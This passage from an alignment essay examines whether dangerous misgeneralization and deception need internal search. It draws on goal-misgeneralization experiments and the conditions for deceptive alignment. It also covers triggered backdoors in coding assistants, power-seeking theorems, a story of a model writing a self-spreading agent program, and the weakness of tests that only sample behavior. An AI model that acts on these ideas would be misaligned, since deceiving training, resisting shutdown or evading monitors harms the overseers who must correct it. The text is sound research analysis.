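6. It therefore does the wrong thing competently.

In step 1, only the training process has to be an optimizer. What the network does internally doesn't matter yet.

Step 2 is about the examples and doesn't need an optimizer. Suppose a training maze has three keys and six chests. An agent that only wants open chests collects all three keys, and so does one that also wants keys for their own sake. If the maze has six keys and three chests, the first agent has no reason to take more than three keys, but the second goes after all six. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation "goal-environment ambiguity" and proves that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new settings. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

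Step 3 attributes a goal to the network. That goal could be a mesa-objective or only a behavioral objective, and the step could be true on either reading.

Step 4 requires control, because the network has to steer through an unfamiliar maze, whatever method it uses. People disagree about whether a network could do this well enough to be dangerous without searching.

Step 5 is the most demanding because it requires the network's goal to carry over to a new setting. A network that acted as though it wanted keys during training might act quite differently later. A search with a fixed criterion would make it likely that the goal carries over. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer should keep pursuing its mesa-objective when conditions change, because it computes its behavior directly from that objective. But a simple rule such as "move toward the nearest key" also carries over,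 as long as keys still look similar.

Step 6 is about results and implies nothing about mechanism. It also does not specify how bad the results are. An agent with too many keys is harmless, and concluding that a system would cause a catastrophe requires further premises about its abilities and situation. Arguments about deception and power-seeking also require such premises.

So internal search would be one way to satisfy steps 3 to 5, but the argument doesn't obviously require it.

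### A network that just heads for the nearest key

Barnett made this point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), using the maze game as one of two counterexamples to the 2019 definition. In this example, the agent is a simple feedforward network, which passes its input through its layers once and outputs an action. It has learned to follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move toward the key. Because it applies this rule of thumb, it isn't a mesa-optimizer under that definition, though to an observer it might seem to search for ways to get as many keys as possible. Its failure in a maze with too many keys therefore doesn't count as a case of a misaligned mesa-objective.

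The key-seeking network's last layer scores each possible move and picks the highest-scoring one, which could be called a small amount of search. Barnett acknowledges this selection but thinks the important computation happens earlier. That seems right, because an image classifier also picks the label with the highest score. A definition loose enough to include the key-seeking network would probably include ordinary classifiers too.

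Barnett's other counterexample is humans, supposedly the standard example of mesa-optimizers. Barnett suspects that people usually consider three or four alternatives at most when deciding, and that habits and heuristics do most of the selecting by narrowing the options to that short list. There is also little reason to think that people compare the alternatives using an explicit objective function. Barnett takes "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective, and predicts that extracting a consistent one from a human brain would be very hard.

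This example is less convincing. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett granted that the deliberations of terrorist organizations might qualify, but he was thinking of ordinary activities such as looking for food, talking and working. If so, the definition may fit people best when they are most dangerous.

Another commenter made a similar point with three prisoners. Alice devotes every free moment to planning an escape. Carol would walk out if she found an open door, but she spends her days reading and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour on his escape, half of it gathering information and half of it thinking hard about how to get out. Psychologically, Bob is much more like Carol. But suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which is 90 percent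 reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, which has a probability of

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he is looking for a plan that makes all five fail together. For the prison's architect, Bob is therefore much more like Alice. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains *some* significant part of a system's behavior, even if it doesn't explain all of it.

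The prisoners weaken Barnett's claim about humans, since people clearly do some explicit planning. They don't affect the key-seeking network, which does none.

Barnett recommended talking about "malign generalization" instead of mesa-optimization. The term covers cases where a system trained on one objective does something so bad once in use that its users would have preferred it to fail completely. Dai asked for a realistic example that didn't involve a mesa-optimizer. Barnett didn't have a detailed one yet, but he argued that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, so a system doesn't have to be a mesa-optimizer to be dangerous. His argument depends on the disputed claim that humans aren't mesa-optimizers.

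### Separating the goal from the search

In a reply that also appears in LessWrong's *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the 2019 paper's authors, agreed that the paper assumes more than the basic worry requires. Mikulik separated two claims that the term "mesa-optimization" runs together:

- *Optimisers*: agents are well described as optimizers.
- *Mesa≠Base*: whatever the right description of agents is, their own goals generally differ from the reward that training used.

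Mikulik was happy to drop the first claim but wanted to keep the second. If a system's goals can differ arbitrarily from the reward, and the system pursues them competently, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of the reward. Neither the key-seeking network nor humans are counterexamples to this claim. It assumes only that one can distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that training used to select the system. According to Mikulik, even the intentional stance, with its quite minimal view of what goals are, allows this distinction.

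Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with three levels of worry, from the most general to the most specific:

| Level | What goes wrong in a new setting | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Most general | The system behaves badly in any way at all | A power station's control network opens every valve after an unfamiliar sensor reading |
| Middle | It makes sense to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective | A network follows a learned rule that takes it from key to key |
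| Most specific | The system runs an explicit search, with an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function | A network predicts the results of many routes and picks the one that yields the most keys |

Shah worried about the middle level, but thought the 2019 paper left most readers worrying about the most specific one. He wanted people to test their proposed solutions against the middle level instead. Mikulik largely agreed, and admitted to usually using "mesa-optimiser" for the middle level, "though strictly that's sinful".

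Shah's statements show how easily the meaning of "mesa-optimizer" shifts. In a December 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he strongly agreed with Barnett's essay and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers as the paper defines them. In the same issue, he also wrote that humans "should count as mesa optimizers". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. These statements are consistent only if "mesa-optimizer" has a broader meaning in some of them than in the paper.

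Barnett preferred the most general level for the time being. When people don't understand a phenomenon, describing what they observe is safer than adopting a theory that may be wrong. A researcher who assumes that every network has an explicit objective may spend years looking for one that doesn't exist. Mikulik accepted the principle but applied it differently, regarding talk of optimization as too theoretical and talk of goals as acceptable.

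The six steps support Mikulik's view. If someone knows only that a system might generalize badly, step 5 has no content, because they can't tell what the system will use its abilities to do. Attributing a goal to the key-seeking network, even loosely, yields a prediction that the experimenters can test by adding more keys.

### Does dangerous competence require search?

Hubinger thought, but was not certain, that all the models most worth worrying about search internally, at least to the extent that humans do. If so, researchers might be able to design a network with a separate part that contains the objective, or identify such a part after training. They could then inspect the objective before anyone relied on the network.

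This hope depends on the definition of "optimizer". Shah pointed out that looking for a mesa-objective in a network's weights probably wouldn't work for a system like Bob, whose behavior mostly has other explanations. It would also fail for the key-seeking network, which contains no objective to find.

In January 2020 Barnett tried to supply the missing example in *malign generalization without internal search*. A network learns to land a small spacecraft in a simulation where the landing pad is always red. It learns a short list of rules, each for one situation. If red ground is to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45 percent and the right one at 50 percent. If red ground is to the right, it swaps the two settings, and if red ground is directly below, it runs both at 35 percent. The network never compares possible flights. If someone later paints a crater red and the landing pad blue,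 the network will guide the craft skillfully into the crater.

A lander with three rules poses little threat, so Barnett imagined a much more capable system with the same structure. Its rules could call powerful subroutines, such as one that proves theorems and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines would search, but the error would come from the rule that called the wrong subroutine, not from any search.

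Hubinger replied that this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case, which fits the mesa-optimization framework well. Someone could understand such a system by reading its rules and then looking at the search each one starts. Barnett answered that an objective full of special cases explains no more than the program itself.

Hubinger's more important reply concerned step 4. Hubinger still thought that a system would need optimization to become robust enough to pose a serious risk, even though simple examples such as the lander may look like capable systems with the wrong goal. Another commenter supported this by asking why humans evolved to search over actions at all if bundles of heuristics worked equally well in complex environments.

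Neither side had decisive evidence. Barnett's larger system is possible in principle, but it gets much of its power from subroutines that search, so it doesn't show that a system without search could be dangerous. It is still a problem for the plan of inspecting a system's objective, because researchers could find a harmless route planner and miss the rule that uses it.

Hubinger was more worried about a structure in which the objective and the optimization keep changing each other. Humans seem to work this way, as when someone's plans lead to experiences that change what they want. Such a system would search, but it might have no fixed objective to read.

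In a later essay, *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, Hubinger conceded that future AI systems will more likely do something "weirder and more complicated than explicit search". The essay still defends the search model, because "something other than search" covers so many possibilities that it hardly predicts anything. This is a reasonable defense of search as a working hypothesis, but it gives no reason to restrict the inner alignment problem to systems that run explicit search.

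### Agents that kept their skill and missed the goal

When Barnett wrote about the maze game, nobody had yet shown that a trained agent would fail in this way. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one best at collecting keys and the other best at opening chests. Mikulik thought the game was promising as a demonstration, but cautioned that an inner alignment failure wouldn't automatically be an example of a mesa-optimizer.

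The best-known demonstration since then uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which the agent starts on the left and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it often missed the coin on the way.

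The reward was correct throughout, so a mistake in it can't explain the failure. The agent also kept its skill. The paper's conference slides distinguish this from a capability failure, in which changing the image's contrast leaves the agent unable to play properly.

The experimenters also trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. The more often this happened in training, the less likely the agents were to run past the coin in the test. This is good evidence for step 2, because the failure became rarer as the training levels distinguished more clearly between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

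The researchers also tested a version of Barnett's game. They trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and then reversed the ratio. According to the summary in *Institutional AI* (2026), the agents collected all the keys even though they could use only half of them.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) returned to this game with a more careful check. An agent might score low in the new mazes because it had learned the wrong goal, or only because it got lost, so the experimenters also counted the keys each agent carried. The test mazes had at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them. The results suggested that low-scoring agents were still competent and used their skill to gather keys.

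*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, it could follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, although it could observe that it was receiving negative rewards.

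None of these results depends on evidence of search. The CoinRun paper defines goal-directedness by what an agent does over time, using the agent and device mixtures of Orseau and colleagues, so a network that searches and one that follows rules of thumb could both qualify. The experiments therefore support all six steps on a behavioral reading, at least for small agents in simple games. For Shah's middle level, they are direct evidence that the problem exists. They provide little evidence about Hubinger's claim that *dangerous* competence needs search, because getting past obstacles in a video game is not dangerous.

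### How much of a goal did the agents have?

The experiments are weaker evidence that the agents had coherent goals. Accounts of CoinRun differ about the agent's goal. The original paper describes it as going to the end of the level, *Institutional AI* describes a preference for a direction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as going to the coin's original location. All three descriptions predict that the agent will run right in an ordinary level. They would predict different behavior in a level that continued past the usual stopping point, or one where the agent started in the middle with the old coin position on its left. A network with a habit of running right and jumping over things would also look much the same, and it might have no stable preference about where it ended up.

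The game with keys and chests has the same problem. The 2025 experimenters found it difficult to define the wrong goal precisely, so they counted keys instead. An agent that slightly overvalues keys, one that values only keys, and one that moves toward whatever key is in view could all carry too many.

A simple goal that predicted an agent's choices across hundreds of environments would be much harder to dismiss as a description invented for one test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes agents from more than 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, aiming to predict its behavior in a new environment from how it was trained. Many of these agents were trained in several stages with different goals, and the paper notes that researchers know comparatively little about how such a sequence shapes an agent's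 final behavior. Language models are also trained in several stages, but the study did not test them.

### Language models

In an early example with a language model, researchers gave DeepMind's Gopher a prompt containing worked examples in which the model had to request the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then gave it an expression with no unknowns, it still produced an unnecessary question. It seemed to have learned the rule "ask at least one question" instead of "ask for what you need". This fits the pattern of goal misgeneralization, but Gopher learned the rule from its prompt, without any change to its parameters, and one unnecessary question is weak evidence of a goal. One of the researchers later said in an online discussion that language models in strange situations still looked competent in some ways, but that the team had trouble attributing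 any simple goal to them.

With language models it is also harder to rule out a fault in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was correct, but no better at being correct. The report classifies this as goal misspecification, because the feedback rewarded convincing answers. That is a failure of outer alignment, so the experiment doesn't test the argument's claim that training can go wrong even when the rewards are right. An experiment would support that claim if the evaluators judged every training answer correctly and the model still learned to sound convincing instead of being correct.

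*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that over a long task even a small difference between the intended goal and the learned one can affect many later actions. One proposed remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of an agent's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for it comes mainly from mathematics, where someone can check each step separately. An agent that pursues the wrong goal may take a long series of steps that each look sensible, and the review finds that this evidence doesn't show that a process reward model would detect the wrong goal.

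## Do power-seeking and deception require a system that plans?

The agents that ran past the coin or hoarded keys did nothing to hide their mistake, and they gained little from it. Some researchers expect worse from more capable systems. A system might behave well in training so that it can pursue a different objective later, or it might gather resources and resist shutdown whatever its objective is. Both behaviors seem to require planning, which makes it harder to argue for dropping internal search from the definition of an optimizer.

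### The conditions for deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Only the first two of its five runs are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the training process replaces its objective, and it goes to A in every later run. It therefore reaches B only once if it goes there in the first run, but three times if it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterward. An agent that knows all this and wants B will do what training rewards until training ends.

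The paper proposes three necessary conditions for this behavior:

| What the system needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| An objective that extends across parameter updates, so that later runs count too | It has no reason to influence the updates, so it always pursues its own objective immediately |
| A model of the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and of what that objective is | It sees no reason to give up anything in the current run |
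| An expectation that the threat of modification will eventually end | Temporary cooperation brings no benefit, so it either always pursues its own objective or never does |

It is unclear when training would favor the first condition, though tasks with consequences that last from one run to the next might. The second could arise from ordinary work. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might read about current AI methods and learn about its own situation. The third seems hard to discover by trial and error, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a system either to reach it by reasoning or to start with some belief that the pressure might stop.

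The agent doesn't have to know when training has ended. Suppose it can't tell which run it is in and goes to B with probability $p$ each time. The expected number of visits to B is

$$p + (1-p)p + 3p(1-p)^2$$

The first two terms cover the training runs, and the last covers the three runs afterwards. The best value is $p = 5/9$, or about 0.56, slightly below the paper's 0.61. The agent then averages 1.13 visits, compared with 1 if it always goes to B, so its incentive to gamble is small in this example.

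Hubinger and colleagues also consider whether training would favor a deceptive system over an aligned one. A deceptive system spends computation looking for a chance to pursue its own objective, so pressure to be fast works against it. But it can infer the base objective from its surroundings instead of storing all of it, so pressure to be compact may favor it. They call this analysis speculative.

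### Could a system deceive without searching?

None of the three conditions includes search. The agent on the grid could contain a fixed rule that sends it to A if updates are still possible and it expects more than one run after they stop, and to B otherwise. This rule would depend on a model of training and serve an objective that covers several runs, but it would never generate or compare plans. It resembles Demski's guided missile, which steers by a formula. A controller could therefore meet all three conditions in principle.

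It is harder to explain how training would produce this rule. During training, an agent with the rule behaves identically to an agent that simply pursues A, so the reward never favors the part of the rule that sends the agent to B. Training therefore can't build up a habit of betrayal the way it builds up a habit of dodging obstacles, where each improvement earns more reward. A planner, however, could work out the strategy from its objective and from knowledge it acquired for other reasons. This is the best reason to associate deception with planning.

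In *Selection vs Control*, Demski similarly suggested that trained systems that steer without searching might be severely misaligned, "but not through explicitly planned treacherous turns". "Treacherous turn" is Nick Bostrom's term for a system's switch from apparent cooperation to open pursuit of its own goal. Demski added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to say such things with confidence.

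In 2020 Demski developed this into a distinction between *mesa-searchers* and *mesa-controllers*. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively toward an objective, including mesa-searchers and systems that use thermostat-like rules or memorized tricks. Controllers without search had seemed less worrying because they don't form strategies from a model of the world.

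Demski doubted this because of evidence that some networks keep improving at a task after their parameters stop changing. For example, such a network tries unfamiliar slot machines and then settles on the one that pays best. A network that has learned how to learn might adapt to new situations and produce clever behavior, whether or not it searches. A commenter was unimpressed, because any network that does well on slot machines has to respond to what it observes, just as a network that plays Pong has to look at the ball.

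Demski's later essay *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that a mesa-controller is as concerning as an equally effective mesa-searcher. It also describes how a system without search might become deceptive. The system could store its goal separately from its knowledge of the world and combine the two with something like a formula. Training could then raise the system's score by improving its knowledge while leaving the wrong goal in place.

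This partly explains where a deceptive rule would come from. If a general procedure turns goals and knowledge into actions, training can reward that procedure on thousands of ordinary tasks, and the system can later apply it to its own situation. But such a system is effectively planning. On this account, deception requires a way to work out what to do from a goal and a model of the world, which a bundle of separate habits lacks, but it doesn't require a search through alternatives. Demski concedes that without an explicitly represented goal, there is little reason to expect one misaligned behavior to come with others that serve the same end.

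Richard Ngo pointed out a problem with the wider category, which is that "mesa-controller" seems to cover any highly competent system. Demski then proposed excluding totally myopic systems, such as a question-answerer that considers nothing beyond its current answer, but wasn't sure how to define "totally myopic". *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* uses "consequentialist models" for systems that accomplish goals in the world with or without search. According to an update to the essay, this is basically the same idea as mesa-controllers.

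Hubinger holds that pseudo-alignment requires only a system that optimizes internally, while deception requires one that directs its optimization at its own actions. Suppose training was meant to reward mathematical proofs with few steps, but the network searches for proofs with few symbols. The network is pseudo-aligned, but it only compares proofs and doesn't predict how outputting one would affect it. To deceive anyone, it would have to choose its outputs for their effects on the people or the process that might change it.

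Judged only by behavior, a treacherous turn is a change from good behavior to bad at an opportune moment, and that doesn't require a system that plans. Suppose an attacker tampers with a coding assistant's training data so that the assistant inserts a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. The assistant will pass every test that omits the phrase. It doesn't have to plan anything, because the attacker has already done the planning. A similar trigger could arise by accident, but there would be no particular reason for it to activate when betrayal would be advantageous.

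A planner that wasn't deceptive during training can also become deceptive later. *More variations on pseudo-alignment* describes a model with the wrong objective that cooperates honestly only because its planning hasn't yet identified deception as a good strategy. It could turn deceptive at any point after release if it came across information that led it to that strategy. A fixed rule could respond to the same information only if it already contained a suitable response.

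### Why different goals might lead to the same behavior

The usual argument that AI systems might seek power, called *instrumental convergence*, is that very different final goals require many of the same intermediate steps. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to buy a yacht both need money, and both need to stay alive. Likewise, an AI system could pursue almost any goal more effectively with more computing power and money, and could pursue hardly any once switched off. A capable system might therefore try to gain resources and avoid being switched off, even if nobody trained it to value either.

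Stated this way, the argument seems to require a system that can work out which steps would help. The system's objective also has to depend on what happens in the world, so internal search alone isn't enough. A pure solver, such as a linear-program solver, searches internally, but gaining resources or surviving wouldn't advance its objective.

In 2021 Turner and other researchers proved mathematically that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. Trained networks rarely act optimally, so it wasn't clear how much this implied about them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that a tendency to seek power doesn't require optimal decision-making.

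Their main illustration is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose he values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
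| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. None of these preferences gives survival any value of its own. Going right is best more often only because it keeps two outcomes available instead of one.

Now suppose Pac-Man gets his favorite outcome only 60 percent of the time, his second choice 30 percent and his least favorite 10 percent. He is still more likely to die than to survive in only two of the six possible rankings, the two in which death is his favorite. Even if he always picked his least favorite outcome, he would die in only two of the six.

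These decision rules are all *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging the preferences can change the choice from death to survival. A Pac-Man who goes left whatever his preferences isn't retargetable, and for him the tendency disappears.

The general theorem compares a smaller set of outcomes $A$ with a larger set $B$. (The theorem itself doesn't require $B$ to be larger, but that is what usually makes a rule retargetable.) Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of the decision rule, such as its preferences, and let $p(A\mid\theta)$ be the probability that it brings about an outcome in $A$. Suppose that every setting that favors $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that favor $B$, and that no two of these rearrangements coincide. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

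$$\#\{\theta : p(B\mid\theta) > p(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\theta : p(A\mid\theta) > p(B\mid\theta)\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". In the Pac-Man example $n$ is 2, and the counts are four and two.

Turner and Tadepalli call a state powerful if an agent there could do well on average across a wide range of reward functions. By this mild definition, avoiding a ghost in Pac-Man counts as seeking power, and so would taking control of a country.

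### What the result assumes about training

The result is relevant to systems that don't plan because it connects a property of the training process, retargetability, to a property of the trained network, power-seeking. Suppose developers successfully trained six Pac-Man networks, one for each row of the table. Four of them would go right, and each of those four might have learned only to turn right.

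However, training has to be good enough to find the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. DQN, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room. Rearranging the rewards outside that room couldn't get it to leave, so it wasn't retargetable toward outcomes there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to keep becoming more retargetable, because people want methods that work for many different tasks. They also suggest that different rewards would give an advanced network different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

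The prediction also depends on what the rearrangement applies to. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down. If the system attaches values to moves, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest value after rearrangement, so a fatal move ranks first four times out of five. If it attaches values to later outcomes, most rearrangements favor climbing down, because the player has to be alive to reach most outcomes. Counting rearrangements therefore supports opposite predictions in the two cases, and only the count based on outcomes suggests that trained systems will seek power.

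The theorem counts possible settings, but developers choose a reward for a purpose, test the result and change the reward if they dislike what they see. The count makes power-seeking look less like a strange accident, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular training run will produce it. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build an unaligned system that seeks power.

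They also thought in 2022 that agents were harmless in this respect because those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions needed for real power-seeking. Current language-model agents can carry out much longer tasks, and some broke into outside computer systems in 2026. But such behavior doesn't by itself establish how much planning happened inside the networks.

Planning matters more when a system has had no practice. A system trained to play Pac-Man can learn to avoid ghosts by dying many times. An AI system is unlikely to get thousands of attempts at evading its operators, so to succeed it would need either a habit from training that happened to carry over or the ability to work out a new method.

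### A dangerous plan from a system with no goal

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues through a story that building a system that only answers questions might not keep us safe. The story is about a very capable language model that predicts text. The model has no wishes and no memory between runs, and it can do the equivalent of only about ten seconds of human thought at a time.

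A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The user reads the program and decides not to run it.

The essay then describes other possible outcomes. The program might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. Or one of the model's many copies might have noticed that the others were badly coordinated and written code to fix this. Later copies could have improved that code, recorded their results in a database and spread across every computer within reach. In this version everyone dies, although the model never wanted paperclips or anything else. It produced the program because training had made it good at finding effective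 answers.

*Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, and that agents are merely the most accessible tool for doing damage. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because the model could recommend a program that calls a different model. One commenter objected that the essay treats agency as independent of optimization power, which the commenter considered clearly false under any reasonable definitions of the two.

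The story does support the narrower conclusion that the *model* doesn't have to be an agent for its output to be dangerous. But the essay grants that even the first short program is an agent, since it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The program also searches, because it generates ideas and tries them. The model itself does a little planning when it estimates what the program will achieve. Most of the planning, though, happens in the software around the network, where someone who inspected only the network would miss it.

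The least certain step is the growth from a few lines of code to a system that improves itself, which the essay describes but doesn't show to be likely. A person also has to run the program, although giving the model permission to run its own code would remove that safeguard. The story has no bearing on deceptive alignment, because the model hides nothing and the user can read the whole program.

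### How much planning is enough?

The three prisoners from the debate over Barnett's essay help with this question. Alice plans her escape all day, Bob works on his for one hour a day, and Carol would leave only if she found an open door. If a good escape plan takes 100 hours of work and Alice works 16 hours a day, she will have one in about a week. Bob will need 100 days, and Carol will never have one. Planning less delays Bob's attempt but doesn't prevent it.

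This assumes that Bob remembers what he worked out the day before. If he forgot everything each night, he could only use plans he could finish within an hour, and a prison that took 100 hours of planning to escape would hold him indefinitely. The language model in the paperclip story starts in that position, with ten seconds instead of an hour. The database changes this by letting each copy build on the work of earlier ones. So how much of a system's activity is planning may matter less than whether the planning can accumulate.

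Occasional planning is also easy to miss. A guard who checks on Bob at a random moment has a 1 in 24 chance of catching him during his hour, and for half of that hour Bob is sitting in his cell thinking, which doesn't look suspicious. Tests that only sample an AI system's behavior have the same weakness.

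## Does training produce networks that search?

Behavioral tests can miss planning that happens only occasionally, so some researchers have looked for it inside trained networks instead. Before they had results, people argued about what training was likely to produce.

### Why training might favor search

According to *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the task determines whether a network does better with rules tuned in advance or with a search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but chess has far too many positions for that.

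A toy model in the chapter makes this more precise. Training can apply $P$ bits of optimization in total, and the network will face $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for completely different behavior. Building a search that contributes $x$ bits in every situation costs $f(x)$ bits. The remaining bits go into habits, and each situation gets an equal share of them. The total for each situation is therefore

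$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose $P$ is 100, and building a search that contributes 10 bits in every kind of situation uses 60 of it, leaving 40 for habits. With two kinds of situation, habits alone provide 50 bits per kind, while search and habits together provide 30. With 20 kinds, habits alone provide 5 bits per kind and the combination provides 12. The combination provides more than habits alone whenever there are more than six kinds of situation.

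In the model, a habit learned for one situation is useless in all the others, which is rarely true in practice. A chess player's habit of protecting the king helps in many positions. Real tasks may therefore need to be much more varied than the model implies before search has an advantage.

The chapter's other main argument is about compression. A program that can find its way through any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in a very long one. If training favors short descriptions, it might produce the general program even when the network only sees one maze.

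A penalty on computing time favors heuristics learned in training over search, because they take less computation to run. Gradient descent also has to reach a search algorithm through a series of small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may not improve performance. Search is also less likely if programmers have already built a hand-written search around the network. It is more likely if the network can save intermediate results and return to them.

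### Search uses up computation

Ivan Vendrov rejected the compression argument in the 2022 essay that treats search as a matter of degree. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. A program that tries every option is often short, but it is slow. In chess, if there are 30 legal moves at each turn, looking at every sequence of three moves means examining about 27,000 positions. But developers who use gradient descent fix the size of the network before training, so a shorter program has no advantage, and any computation used to compare options is unavailable for better heuristics.

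Vendrov allowed for exceptions, such as randomized mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn, so a network loses little by searching. The argument also doesn't apply to systems that steer without comparing options.

Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search*, objected that many people had the wrong kind of search in mind, one that generates complete plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead notices that stores are everywhere and free time is scarce, so they first find a gap in their calendar and then choose a store near wherever they will be. Each step rules out many plans without considering them one by one.

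Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as any process that takes a problem from a broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It can make a hard problem easier by ignoring some of the constraints. For example, a route planner can ignore the roads and use straight-line distance to estimate which junctions are worth exploring. This method works for many destinations, and similar methods work for many other problems, so they would be useful to a network repeatedly.

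This argument moved Vendrov "substantially towards expecting" networks to learn something like A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that uses such estimates. But Vendrov still thought the compression argument was wrong, because the usual training penalties favor small parameter values rather than short programs. If a model like GPT-3 contained a compact program, developers should have been able to shrink it by a factor of 10 to 100, but they managed a factor of about two. Another commenter saw no reason to expect such a large factor and suspected that small parameter values and short descriptions might go together, but the exchange didn't settle the question.

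Vendrov and Wentworth also continued to disagree about what counts as search. Vendrov counted candidates, so A*, which may evaluate millions, was clearly search, while a person who considers a few dozen was hardly searching. Wentworth cared about whether a method could solve many kinds of problem. Wentworth's sense seems more relevant to inner alignment, because the worry is about systems that can pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar circumstances. That sense is also harder to test, since researchers would have to give a network new goals and see whether it could still plan for them. *Searching for Search*, a later 2022 essay, concluded that researchers had very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks.

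### Reading and changing activations

Most of the evidence since then comes from game-playing networks. Researchers study their *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network calculates on the way to its output. They train a *probe*, a small model, to predict a fact from these numbers. A typical probe calculates a separate weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A probe this simple can't compute much by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the network has already computed the fact. To check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on the activations of a network with random parameters.

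A probe can't show that the network uses the information. For that, researchers need an *intervention*, which means changing some activations partway through the calculation and seeing what happens to the output. They might set the activations to zero, add something to them, or replace them with activations from a run on a different input (activation patching).

### Look-ahead in a chess network

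Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search, but the network can choose moves by itself in a single pass through its 15 layers. Playing this way, the network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs that this network considers future moves.

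"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. The paper counts each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third. The network receives only the starting position and has separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

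For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered which move the network preferred. They then patched activations from the altered board into the normal run, one square at a time. If the network chose its move without looking ahead, the square where the third move lands should have no special importance. But patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Patching the most influential of the 61 unrelated squares lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 percent to 37 percent.

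They also found a component that often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe modeled on this component predicted the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random parameters.

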